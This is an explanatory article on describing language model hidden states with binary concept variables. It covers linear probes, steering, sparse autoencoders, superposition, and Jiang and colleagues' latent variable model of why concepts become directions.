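# Modelling a language model's hidden states as sets of binary concept variables

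## What it means to describe a hidden state by yes-or-no concepts

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. To do this, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states. These numbers get their meaning from training rather than from a designer, so researchers who want to understand or control a model have to work out afterwards what they represent. One proposal is that a hidden state records the answers to many yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, whether it is in French, or whether the person it mentions is a woman. This is a heavy simplification, but it lets theorists prove things about language models, and several methods for reading and altering a model's internal states are based on it.

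### From text to probabilities

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. They are trained on next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of existing text and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

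A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Mistral-7B, a small open model popular in this research, has 32. At each layer, the model computes a hidden state for every position in the text. This is a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, that can draw on all the text up to that position. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's hidden state at the last position, so anything it has computed about the text can affect that token only through this vector.

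That last step is simple enough to write down exactly. Call the text so far the context, $x$, and call its final hidden state the embedding, $f(x)$. Each token $y$ in the vocabulary has a vector of the same length, its unembedding $g(y)$. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product, $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, which is the token's score. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

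$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one.

Suppose a warm film review breaks off at "This movie is", and its embedding is (2, 1). The vocabulary holds only "great", with unembedding (1, 0), "terrible", with (−1, 0), and "long", with (0, 1). The scores are 2, −2 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27. The odds of "great" against "terrible" depend only on the inner product of the embedding with the difference between their unembeddings. Here that is 4, so the odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1. An embedding of (−2, 1) would swap the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" and leave "long" at 0.27. In this tiny model, only the first coordinate encodes sentiment.

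### One concept, on or off

A binary concept variable equals 1 if a concept applies and 0 if it does not. For sentiment, 1 could mean positive and 0 negative. A concept set is a collection of these variables, and a concept assignment gives each variable in the set a value, such as (1, 0, 1) for a set of three. Each new variable doubles the number of possible assignments, so twenty variables can distinguish more than a million kinds of text. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of next-token prediction from such variables in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*.

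To connect the variables with hidden states one needs a rule for reading a concept off a vector. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, gives the usual one. Each concept has a direction $d$ and a threshold $\tau$, and the concept is present in a vector $h$ exactly when $h\cdot d \ge \tau$. The threshold cuts the space in two along a flat boundary, and a concept assignment corresponds to the region on the right side of every cut. Xiong offers this rule only for the idealised case, because real concepts rarely separate perfectly, and for practical use replaces the hard cut with a smooth one,

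$$P(\text{concept present}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(h\cdot d - \tau)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The number $\alpha$ sets how steeply it climbs. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the curve turns back into an on/off switch.

### The sentiment unit of 2017

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gives an early and unusually clear example of a yes-or-no concept in a hidden state. It describes a language model trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews without sentiment labels. The model was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one step at a time and carries a single running state forward. It predicted bytes instead of tokens, and its state had 4,096 units. A sentiment classifier later fitted to the state gave most of its weight to one unit. On IMDB film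 reviews, the distribution of this unit's values had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold on the unit sorted the reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Holding the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote produced favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively, though some of the unfavourable ones still contained praise.

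It is hard to find a later result that fits the binary picture as well, but the data contributed to the fit. The model was trained only on product reviews, where nearly every sentence conveys some approval or disapproval. The IMDB benchmark leaves out lukewarm reviews, so some of the gap between the humps comes from the choice of texts. The same model set a record on the two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank benchmark but fell slightly short of the best system on the version with finer grades of sentiment.

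### Directions, probes and dictionaries

In models trained on all kinds of text, a concept rarely has its own unit. The linear representation hypothesis makes the weaker claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and this direction may mix many units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) represent concepts with directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ and strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ by the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. In the binary version, each strength is either zero or a fixed value, so switching a concept on adds the same vector whatever else is true of the text. This would explain why, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Elhage and colleagues also give a reason to expect directions. Each layer begins with a linear operation, so if a concept lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer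 can pick it out in a single step. Authors differ on how much the hypothesis claims. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) separate a strong version, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version; GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is so loose that no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

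A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a language model plausibly needs more concepts than that. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When they were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example, in which two on/off concepts share one number, $h = C_1 - C_2$. A positive $h$ is read as $C_1$ being on, and a negative $h$ as $C_2$ being on. This reading is correct unless both concepts are on, in which case they cancel and both look absent. If each is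 on in 5% of texts, independently of the other, that happens in one text in 400, but the errors become more frequent as the concepts become more common. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear read-out must recover each one.

Superposition also makes the binary picture harder to test, because binary concepts can give graded readings. For example, neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a concept that is fully on adds about 0.31 to the reading of a neighbour that is off.

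A linear probe is a simple classifier for hidden states. The experimenter collects texts with known sentiment, records the hidden state $h$ for each, and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(w\cdot h + b)$ is near 1 for positive texts and near 0 for negative ones. The weights give a concept direction, and the point where the output crosses one half gives a threshold. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted such a probe to adjectives in template film reviews and also computed the difference between the average positive and average negative hidden states. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical. A probe can fail because the experimenter has chosen the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on records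 of the board game Othello, where probes for black against white stones were right 62–75% of the time. Probes for "my stone" against "your stone", defined relative to the player about to move, reached 99%.

Steering changes a hidden state while the model is running. Usually, the experimenter adds a multiple of a concept direction at some layer, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, and the later layers run on the result. Tigges and colleagues started from a glowing film review and added increasingly large negative multiples of the sentiment direction. The continuations became more and more negative and stayed fairly coherent. In a related test, they replaced only the hidden state's component along the sentiment direction with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. On real film-review phrases in the model Pythia-1.4b, this reversed the output for 53.5% of pairs with a direction optimised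 for that effect, 16.8% with the linear probe's direction, and 0.6% with a random one. So a direction that classifies well can still be poor at changing the model's output.

Probes require someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns from unlabelled hidden states, does not. It rebuilds each hidden state from a few active units out of a large stock. In the basic design of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the units take the values $a(h)$ and the rebuilt state is $\hat h$:

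$$a(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows most units to stay exactly off. Training adjusts the matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$, and the directions $d_i$ to minimise $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i(h)$. The first term penalises differences between $h$ and its copy $\hat h$, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each $d_i$ is a candidate concept direction. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a very small language model and studied 4,096 of the resulting units in detail. An active unit can take any positive value, whereas binary autoencoders restrict units to on and off. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of such features or the features are only a convenient description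 after the fact, though finding similar features in different models inclined them to think that the features have some independent existence.

### A useful falsehood

Describing hidden states by binary concept variables is an idealisation, meaning that it deliberately leaves out or distorts detail so that what remains is simple enough to reason with. School physics does the same when it assumes a frictionless surface. No such surface exists, but the calculation is nearly right for a puck on ice and badly wrong for a crate on carpet. Sentiment comes in degrees, but that alone is no reason to reject a binary description of it. To evaluate the description, we need to know which facts about hidden states it gets right, where it fails, and what measurement would reveal the failure.

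The distribution of readings along a concept direction can help show whether the concept is binary. Two peaks support the binary picture, as with the 2017 sentiment unit. For ordinary web text, Tigges and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's sentiment readings into 20 bands of equal width and had GPT-4 label sample tokens from each. Negative words filled one end and positive words the other, with a broad range of neutral words between them. A single yes-or-no variable can't represent negative, neutral and positive words as three separate groups. Two variables, "is it positive?" and "is it negative?", can, because neutral words are "no" on both. The finding therefore counts against using a single variable for sentiment, but not against binary concepts in general.

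Emotions are harder to describe with yes-or-no concepts. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, compared how models arrange emotions internally with human ratings on two continuous scales, pleasantness and excitement. The match was statistically significant in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B. The models' arrangements curved slightly into a V shape, with neutral at the point, but a flat approximation still worked well.

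A more demanding test is whether concept vectors simply add. If switching sentiment on always adds the same vector, a negative text and its positive twin should differ by that vector, whether both are formal or both are casual. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write such twins for 221 everyday events, in four tones and for four kinds of reader, and ran them through Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Averaged over many events, the differences pointed almost the same way as the sentiment direction estimated from the training examples, with median cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.98. For individual pairs, that direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference. Much of the remainder may come from wording, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience. Twins share their tone,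 so a separate tone variable that only added its own vector would have cancelled out. The pairs therefore share a sentiment direction, but the assumption that concepts add without affecting one another does not strictly hold.

### Three claims under one name

People who say that a model "has" a binary concept may mean that the concept is binary in language or in the world, that the hidden state stores it, or that the model computes with it. Each claim needs its own evidence because any of them can be true without the others.

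Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, finds that the best examples of binary concepts in language come from grammar. For example, "a student" takes "is" and never "are", though "a group of students" allows both. Word meaning is much less clear-cut, with no firm rule for choosing between "fast" and "swift". Negation often doesn't simply reverse sentiment either, since a person who is "not unhappy" need not be happy.

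What a hidden state stores about a concept is what someone can recover from it, and the stored form need not be graded or yes-or-no just because the concept is. Boleda points out that networks contain S-shaped functions, which respond smoothly to middling inputs and almost like switches to extreme ones, so a network could in principle round a fuzzy distinction to something close to yes or no. Storage can also be graded. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain and varied only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous. The readings along the emotion directions changed with the dose.

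Recovering a concept from a hidden state does not establish that the model uses it. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes a sentiment direction in Llama-3-8B that ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one about 77% of the time, and warns that such a direction may merely be correlated with sentiment. Lee and colleagues also distinguish forming a representation from using it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. The lowest is that some decoder predicts the concept better with the hidden state than without it, and the highest is that a concept-based account correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to.

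Evidence that a model uses a concept has to come from interventions, and there is a fair amount of it for sentiment. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying phrases from film reviews. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and computed an Elo rating for each activity from its choices. Adding the "blissful" direction to the hidden states for an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

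None of these interventions shows that the model computes with a *binary* variable, because a graded quantity would produce the same results. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change the hidden state a little at a time and see whether the output stays the same until some threshold and then jumps. When Tigges and colleagues steered film reviews by increasing amounts, the text changed smoothly.

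## Write down the model: concepts, contexts and next tokens

To prove anything about yes-or-no concepts, theorists need an exact account of how concepts relate to text. Jiang and colleagues gave the first full account in 2024. It is a latent variable model, meaning that it explains observable text using concepts that nobody observes directly. The context fixes the values of some concepts and leaves the others open. The model draws the open values at random, and the completed list of values determines the next token.

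### One concept between context and output

The account builds on an earlier definition of a single concept. For Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, a concept is anything about a language model's output that can change on its own. The output can switch from English to French and keep its meaning, or switch from describing a man to describing a woman and stay in English. They formalise this with a concept variable $W$ that the context $X$ causes and that is itself a cause of the output $Y$:

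$$X \to W \to Y$$

If the text so far is about a monarch, it makes one gender more likely than the other, and the gender then determines whether the next token is "king" or "queen".

Park and colleagues took this approach from *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023), which studies programs that make images from text. A few months before Park and colleagues' paper, *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) also included a concept variable in the process by which a language model produces text, and described this as a minor departure from reality. It is a departure because an ordinary language model computes the probabilities of all tokens directly from the embedding, without first drawing a value for gender and then looking for a word to match. A concept variable therefore describes those probabilities, and the description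 can be accurate even if no part of the network corresponds to $W$.

Counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of tokens that differ in only one concept, connect the variable to actual words. For example, "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. Park and colleagues assume that one can always tell the concept's value from the output, so "king" always means male. This lets them specify a concept such as gender by listing its pairs, without defining it. They also give each concept an order, such as from male to female, because swapping two vectors changes the sign of their difference. They call two concepts *causally separable* if every combination of their values makes sense. Gender and English-or-French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't change into both languages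 at once.

This definition leaves out many concepts. Park and colleagues use only binary concepts to keep the exposition simple, and their word pairs contain only words that are single tokens in Meta's open model LLaMA-2. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that no pair of tokens captures truthfulness, and that many concepts take a phrase, a sentence or a paragraph to express. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept researchers have found in the hidden states of Claude 3 Sonnet. A text can be about the bridge or not, but no word differs from "Golden Gate Bridge" only in not being about the bridge.

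### From one concept to a whole set

Jiang and colleagues replace the single variable with a set, $C_1, \dots, C_m$, which should contain every concept that matters for predicting text. A concept assignment $c$ has $m$ entries, one for each concept.

Concepts in real text go together in all sorts of ways, so the variables cannot simply be independent. Jiang and colleagues connect them in a Markov random field. This is a graph with lines between some of the variables, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours:

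$$p(C_i \mid \text{all other concepts}) = p(C_i \mid \text{neighbours of } C_i)$$

Suppose there are only two lines, one joining "about royalty" to "formal" and the other joining "formal" to "old-fashioned". Texts about royalty may then tend to be old-fashioned, but only through formality. Once we know that a text is formal, also knowing that it is about royalty doesn't help us predict whether it is old-fashioned.

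How much this restricts the concepts depends on the graph. If a line joins every pair, any pattern of correlation is possible, and describing seven concepts takes 127 probabilities. If the seven form a chain, it takes 13. If there are no lines, the concepts are independent and it takes seven. The theory works equally well with arrows instead of lines, and Jiang and colleagues chose lines only because the notation is simpler.

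Next, a function maps each assignment to a different token, so the token determines the value of every concept in the set. Jiang and colleagues assume this one-to-one mapping for convenience. It guarantees that every concept has counterfactual pairs, because changing one value in an assignment always changes the token.

A context usually reveals less than a token does. Some assignments could have given rise to a context $x$ and others could not. Those that could form the set

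$$\mathcal{C}^x = \{\,c : P(x \mid c) \neq 0\,\}.$$

A concept is a core concept of $x$ if it has the same value in every member of this set. Every assignment that could lead to "The ruler of a kingdom is a" has royalty switched on, so royalty is a core concept. The ruler is male in some of these assignments and female in others, so gender is not a core concept.

For each concept, then, a context has one of three values: yes, no, or not yet settled, which Jiang and colleagues write as $\diamond$. The third value does not mean that the concept is half present. It means that the text so far is compatible with both answers. With royalty and gender as the only concepts there are nine kinds of context, of which these are four:

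| Context | Royal? | Female? | Possible next tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her Majesty is a" | yes | yes | queen |
| "The ruler of a kingdom is a" | yes | $\diamond$ | king, queen |
| "She is a" | $\diamond$ | yes | queen, woman |
| "I met a" | $\diamond$ | $\diamond$ | king, queen, man, woman |

With $m$ concepts there are $2^m$ assignments and $3^m$ contexts, so seven concepts give 128 assignments and 2,187 contexts. Of these contexts, 128 fix the value of every concept and leave one possible next token. One context fixes no values and leaves all 128 tokens possible.

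The last ingredient is the rule for predicting the next token:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid c_{\mathrm{core}(x)})$$

Here $c$ is the assignment that belongs to token $y$, and $c_{\mathrm{core}(x)}$ stands for the values of the core concepts. The first equality follows from the one-to-one map. The second is a modelling assumption that the text affects the next token only through the concept values it establishes. For example, if the text establishes that the person is royal, the probability of "queen" is the share of women among royal assignments, weighted by how common each assignment is.

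In this setting, a language model amounts to two lookup tables, one with an embedding for each of the $3^m$ contexts and one with an unembedding for each of the $2^m$ assignments. Training adjusts the entries until the softmax of their inner products matches the probabilities above. All texts with the same settled values share one embedding. The theory doesn't cover how a network's earlier layers determine which values a text has settled, so Lee and colleagues warn against using its results to justify claims about any layer but the last.

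### King, queen, man, woman

An example shows how the softmax implements this rule. The two concepts are the same as before, with 1 for royal and 1 for female, and the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" has the embedding (3, 0.2).

| Token | Assignment (royal, female) | Unembedding | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 3.2 | 0.597 |
| queen | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 2.8 | 0.400 |
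| man | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | −2.8 | 0.0015 |
| woman | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) | −3.2 | 0.0010 |

The odds of "king" against "queen" are $e^{3.2-2.8} = e^{0.4}$, or 1.49 to 1, and the odds of "man" against "woman" are the same. The two pairs have equal odds under every possible embedding, because subtracting "queen" from "king" gives (0, 2), and so does subtracting "woman" from "man". Similarly, the first coordinate, which represents royalty, makes "king" about 403 times as likely as "man", and "queen" about 403 times as likely as "woman".

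Under the rule, "man" and "woman" should have a probability of exactly zero, because the context has settled that the person is royal. The softmax would give exactly zero only if the embedding were infinitely long, but it gets closer as the embedding gets longer. Raising the first coordinate from 3 to 5, for example, cuts the combined probability of "man" and "woman" from about 1 in 400 to about 1 in 22,000. This endless push towards longer vectors is central to Jiang and colleagues' explanation of how concepts come to have directions.

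In the embedding, a settled concept has a value far from zero and an unsettled one has a value near zero. Here royalty is 3, while gender is 0.2, which corresponds to the odds of 1.49 to 1. "Her Majesty is a" settles both concepts, and an embedding of (3, −3) would give "queen" a probability of 0.995. Xiong's threshold rule for the idealised case ignores the difference between settled and unsettled concepts. With the gender threshold at zero, it classifies the ruler as a man because 0.2 is positive, although the text leaves the ruler's gender open. The rule would need a third region between yes and no for unsettled concepts.

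The parallelogram of unembeddings also cannot always match the data when concepts are correlated. Suppose that 60% of the royals in the training text are men, but only 50% of the commoners. Contexts that settle royalty can be handled by setting the second coordinate to about 0.2 for royals and 0 for commoners. But "I met a" leaves both concepts open, so it needs odds of 1.5 for "king" against "queen" and 1 for "man" against "woman". No embedding can provide both if the difference between the unembeddings of "king" and "queen" is identical to the difference between those of "man" and "woman". To match the data exactly, a language model would have to make the two differences differ, for instance by using a third dimension. Describing language with binary variables is therefore not enough to explain identical differences.

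### At most fourteen concepts

The one-to-one map is the most restrictive of the assumptions. If every assignment needs its own token, the vocabulary must have at least $2^m$ tokens. LLaMA-2 has 32,000, which allows at most fourteen concepts, since fourteen need 16,384 tokens and fifteen need 32,768. A vocabulary of a million tokens would raise the limit only to nineteen. Four of the five authors explicitly adopted the requirement in a follow-up, *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), where the vocabulary has exactly $2^m$ tokens and each assignment, read as a binary number, gives the number of its token. Yet Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, and Jiang and colleagues reused them in their own experiments on that model. If these could all combine freely, they would need more than 134 million tokens.

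The limit also depends on the assumption that every assignment occurs. Without it, a thousand concepts could fit into LLaMA-2's vocabulary if only 32,000 of the possible assignments had a nonzero probability. That is closer to real language, which has no royal version of "Tuesday", but it undermines the reason for having a one-to-one map. Changing one value in the assignment for "Tuesday" would usually give an assignment without a token, so most words would have no counterfactual partner for most concepts.

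Common words cause a worse problem. Positive and negative film reviews both use "the" often. If sentiment is in the concept set, "the" must have a value for it, say positive. Once the context of a negative review has set sentiment to negative, the prediction rule gives every positive token, including "the", a probability of zero for the rest of the review.

One could reply that the variables describe the next token, not the passage. Separate variables for positive and negative sentiment could then both be 0 for a neutral word like "the". That removes the contradiction, but it also removes the passage's sentiment from the concept set, except where the next token expresses it. This is a significant loss, because the 2017 sentiment unit was interesting for tracking sentiment across a whole review.

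Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give two reasons against the one-to-one map. Different combinations of concepts can produce the same observable result, and some concepts, such as a speaker's intention, may shape a sentence without being visible in it. They drop the assumption from their own model. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) points out that a token typically reflects only a few concepts, while a concept may correspond to many tokens. Jiang and colleagues themselves note that the assumption might not hold in large language models. The assumption is best seen as a way to make proofs tractable, and results that depend on it need separate support before anyone applies them to a real vocabulary.

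### Hints that settle nothing

One weakness of the prediction rule is that it ignores evidence short of certainty. In "The ruler of a kingdom, who has a thick beard, is a", the beard makes "king" much more likely. But as long as a bearded queen is possible, gender is not a core concept, and the prediction is the same as without the beard. Adding "bearded" to the concept set would let the Markov random field link it to gender, but the one-to-one map would then require separate tokens for a bearded king and a clean-shaven one.

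Bayes' rule shows exactly what the modelling choice requires. The probability of an assignment given the context is proportional to how likely the context is under that assignment, times how common the assignment is:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto P(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

This agrees with $p(c \mid c_{\mathrm{core}(x)})$ only if $P(x \mid c)$ is the same for every assignment $c$ that matches the core values. For example, the context must be equally likely whether the concepts describe a king or a queen.

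Either-or information gets lost in the same way. Only the assignments (1, 0) and (0, 1) are compatible with the context "The guest is either a king or an ordinary woman. The guest is a". They disagree on both royalty and gender, so the context has no core concepts. The rule therefore gives "queen" and "man" the same probabilities as in a context with no information about royalty or gender, even though the text rules out both words.

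Real language models respond to text that should make no difference. In the elephants paper, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and it predicted "Paris". When they put "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" in front, it predicted "Chicago". The added sentence is true and doesn't change where the tower is, so a prediction based on settled facts should have stayed the same. LLaMA-2 gave the wrong answer after the sentence was repeated several times. The researchers found the same effect on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 factual prompts, each with a true and a false answer. Telling the models not to think of the false answer made them more likely to rank it above the true one, and repeating the instruction strengthened the effect. These models are old and small, so the experiment doesn't show how often current ones make this mistake, but it does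 show that a trained model's predictions can depend on which words have appeared as well as on what they establish.

The elephants paper handles this with a different account of contexts, in which the words are noisy clues to the answer. Someone first picks the assignment $z^*$ of the token to predict, then draws the assignment $z$ of each context token (except the last, which is always a clue) from

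$$p(z \mid z^*) = \omega\, \pi(z \mid z^*) + (1-\omega)\,\mathrm{Unif}(z).$$

With probability $\omega$ the token is a clue, and otherwise it is random noise. Clues come from a chosen set of assignments that excludes $z^*$. Within that set, $\pi$ is proportional to $e^{-D/\beta}$, where $D$ is the number of concepts on which $z$ and $z^*$ differ and $\beta$ controls how quickly the probability falls with $D$. If the answer is "Paris", then "capital" and "France" would be good clues because each shares a concept with it. In this version a single word can shift the odds without determining the value of any concept, as the beard example requires. The concepts are still binary and the map to tokens is still one-to-one, so neither assumption requires three-valued contexts.

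### When assignments or contexts are missing

Jiang and colleagues assume in most of their proofs that the training data include every assignment and every three-valued context. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The number of assignments and contexts grows exponentially with the number of concepts, and many of them don't correspond to any natural token or sentence.

They therefore ran simulations with gaps in the data. They drew assignments from randomly built concept graphs, hid some of the values, and trained embeddings and unembeddings to predict the full assignment from the visible part. For each concept, they took pairs of vectors that differed only in that concept and measured how nearly parallel the differences were, using average cosine similarity.

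Leaving some contexts out of training did little harm. With ten concepts, there are 1,024 ways to choose which values to hide. Training on at most 50 of these ways gave a similarity of 0.97 for the unembeddings and 0.95 for the embeddings. With at most 100, the similarities were 0.96 and 0.92.

The vectors were less parallel when some assignments had a probability of zero and the contexts were incomplete too. The unembeddings stayed fairly parallel, at 0.95 for ten concepts and 0.90 for twelve, but the embeddings fell to 0.78 and 0.55. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training may have been too short for a problem of this size, since twelve concepts allow 531,441 contexts, or that the extra zero probabilities may themselves have caused the misalignment.

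They conclude that the linear structure is robust to these gaps, which is fair for the unembeddings but too strong for the embeddings, the hidden states that researchers want to read. Real vocabularies also leave far larger gaps than a twelve-concept simulation can reproduce. If the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2 could vary freely, its tokens would cover at most one assignment in about 4,200.

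## Why training may store each concept as a direction

Yes-or-no concepts do not automatically get directions, as the example of royals and commoners showed. Jiang and colleagues therefore look to training to explain why concepts get them. They call a concept linearly encoded if the difference vectors of all its counterfactual pairs point the same way, whatever their lengths. They give two arguments, one based on the probabilities that a language model has to learn and one based on gradient descent, the algorithm used to learn them.

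### Equal odds, equal differences

The log-odds of a concept are the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Take a counterfactual pair, and let $c^1$ be the assignment with concept $i$ on and $c^0$ the one with it off. Dividing one softmax probability by the other cancels the denominator, so in any context $d$

$$\ln\frac{\hat p(c^1\mid d)}{\hat p(c^0\mid d)} = f(d)\cdot\big(g(c^1)-g(c^0)\big),$$

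where $\hat p$ is the language model's probability. The inner product of a difference vector with a context is therefore the log-odds that the model gives the pair in that context.

Suppose that concept $i$ is independent of all the others and that the model has learned its odds correctly. Then every context that leaves the concept open gives the same log-odds,

$$r_i = \ln\frac{p(C_i=1)}{p(C_i=0)},$$

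whichever pair we look at. So "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" have the same inner product with each of these contexts, and hence with every weighted sum of them. The set of all such sums is the span of the contexts. Two vectors that have the same inner product with everything in a span have the same projection onto it. This is the log-odds theorem: once projected onto the span of the contexts that leave a concept open, the difference vectors of all its pairs agree. Jiang and colleagues say only that the projections are parallel, but their proof makes them equal.

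In the four-token example from the previous section, this is enough to determine the difference vectors of both male–female pairs. If 60% of people in the text are male, whether royal or not, the log-odds of male against female are about 0.4. Contexts about a royal have the embedding (3, 0.2), and contexts about a commoner have (−3, 0.2). These two vectors span the plane, so only one vector, (0, 2), has an inner product of 0.4 with both. Both difference vectors must therefore equal (0, 2).

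Now suppose half the people are male. The log-odds are zero, so the embeddings become (3, 0) and (−3, 0), which span only the horizontal axis. Every difference vector for gender has zero projection onto that axis, so the theorem still holds but reduces to 0 = 0 and doesn't determine where the vectors point. In the plane they must lie on the vertical axis, but the thousands of dimensions in a real model leave many possible directions. It would be strange if a concept with a 60:40 split got a direction and one with a 50:50 split did not, so the log-odds can hardly be the whole explanation.

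The condition is also stronger than it looks, because it applies even in contexts where the words cannot occur. After "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the model of the previous section gives "man" and "woman" zero probability, so the training data contain no odds between them. The theorem still requires the trained model to put the odds between them at 1.5 to 1. If we count only contexts in which all four words are possible, just "I met a" remains, and the two difference vectors need to agree only along a single direction.

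For concepts that depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result. If a concept has $k$ neighbours in the graph, they project its difference vectors onto the span of contexts that settle all the neighbours but not the concept itself. The projections then lie in a subspace of at most $2^k$ dimensions, which is a line with no neighbours and can be a plane with one. They connect this with an earlier finding that truthfulness takes up several directions in a language model. But the bound doubles with each added neighbour. The seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has embeddings with 4,096 ($2^{12}$) dimensions, so the bound places no restriction on a concept with twelve neighbours.

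Several older theories of word vectors also relied on matching probability ratios. Jiang and colleagues think it is too strong an assumption that the log-odds match in every context. In their simulations, directions appeared even when they chose the graphs and the odds at random.

### The widest margin

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the model's weights a little in the direction that reduces its error fastest. When many settings of the weights would fit the data equally well, the algorithm still tends towards particular ones. Researchers call this tendency its implicit bias.

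Jiang and colleagues found a small classification problem hidden inside next-token prediction. Consider the contexts "He is a" and "She is a", which settle gender and nothing else. After the first, "king" is possible and "queen" is not, and after the second it is the other way round. Write $\Delta$ for the unembedding of "king" minus that of "queen". The odds of the wrong word in the two contexts add up to

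$$L = e^{-\Delta\cdot f(\text{He is a})} + e^{\Delta\cdot f(\text{She is a})}.$$

This is the exponential loss of a linear classifier with weights $\Delta$, which has to put "He is a" on its positive side and "She is a" on its negative side. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making $\Delta$ longer. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that the direction of such a vector approaches the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example on either side.

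The maximum-margin direction depends only on the embeddings of the two contexts, and these contexts are the same for "man" minus "woman" as for every other pair that differs in gender. So if the embeddings stay fixed, all the difference vectors turn towards one direction, no matter where they started.

Suppose "He is a" has the embedding (1, 2) and "She is a" has (1, −2). The difference vectors of the two pairs start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their cosine similarity is −1. With a step size of 0.1, it rises to −0.21 after one step and 0.07 after two, and it approaches 1 as training continues. Both vectors turn towards (0, 1), the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

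In real training the embeddings change too. To see what this does, take two vectors $u$ and $v$ with the loss $e^{-u\cdot v}$, which falls as their inner product grows. Each step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, adds $\eta L v$ to $u$ and $\eta L u$ to $v$. Adding and subtracting these two updates gives

$$u+v \;\to\; (1+\eta L)(u+v), \qquad u-v \;\to\; (1-\eta L)(u-v).$$

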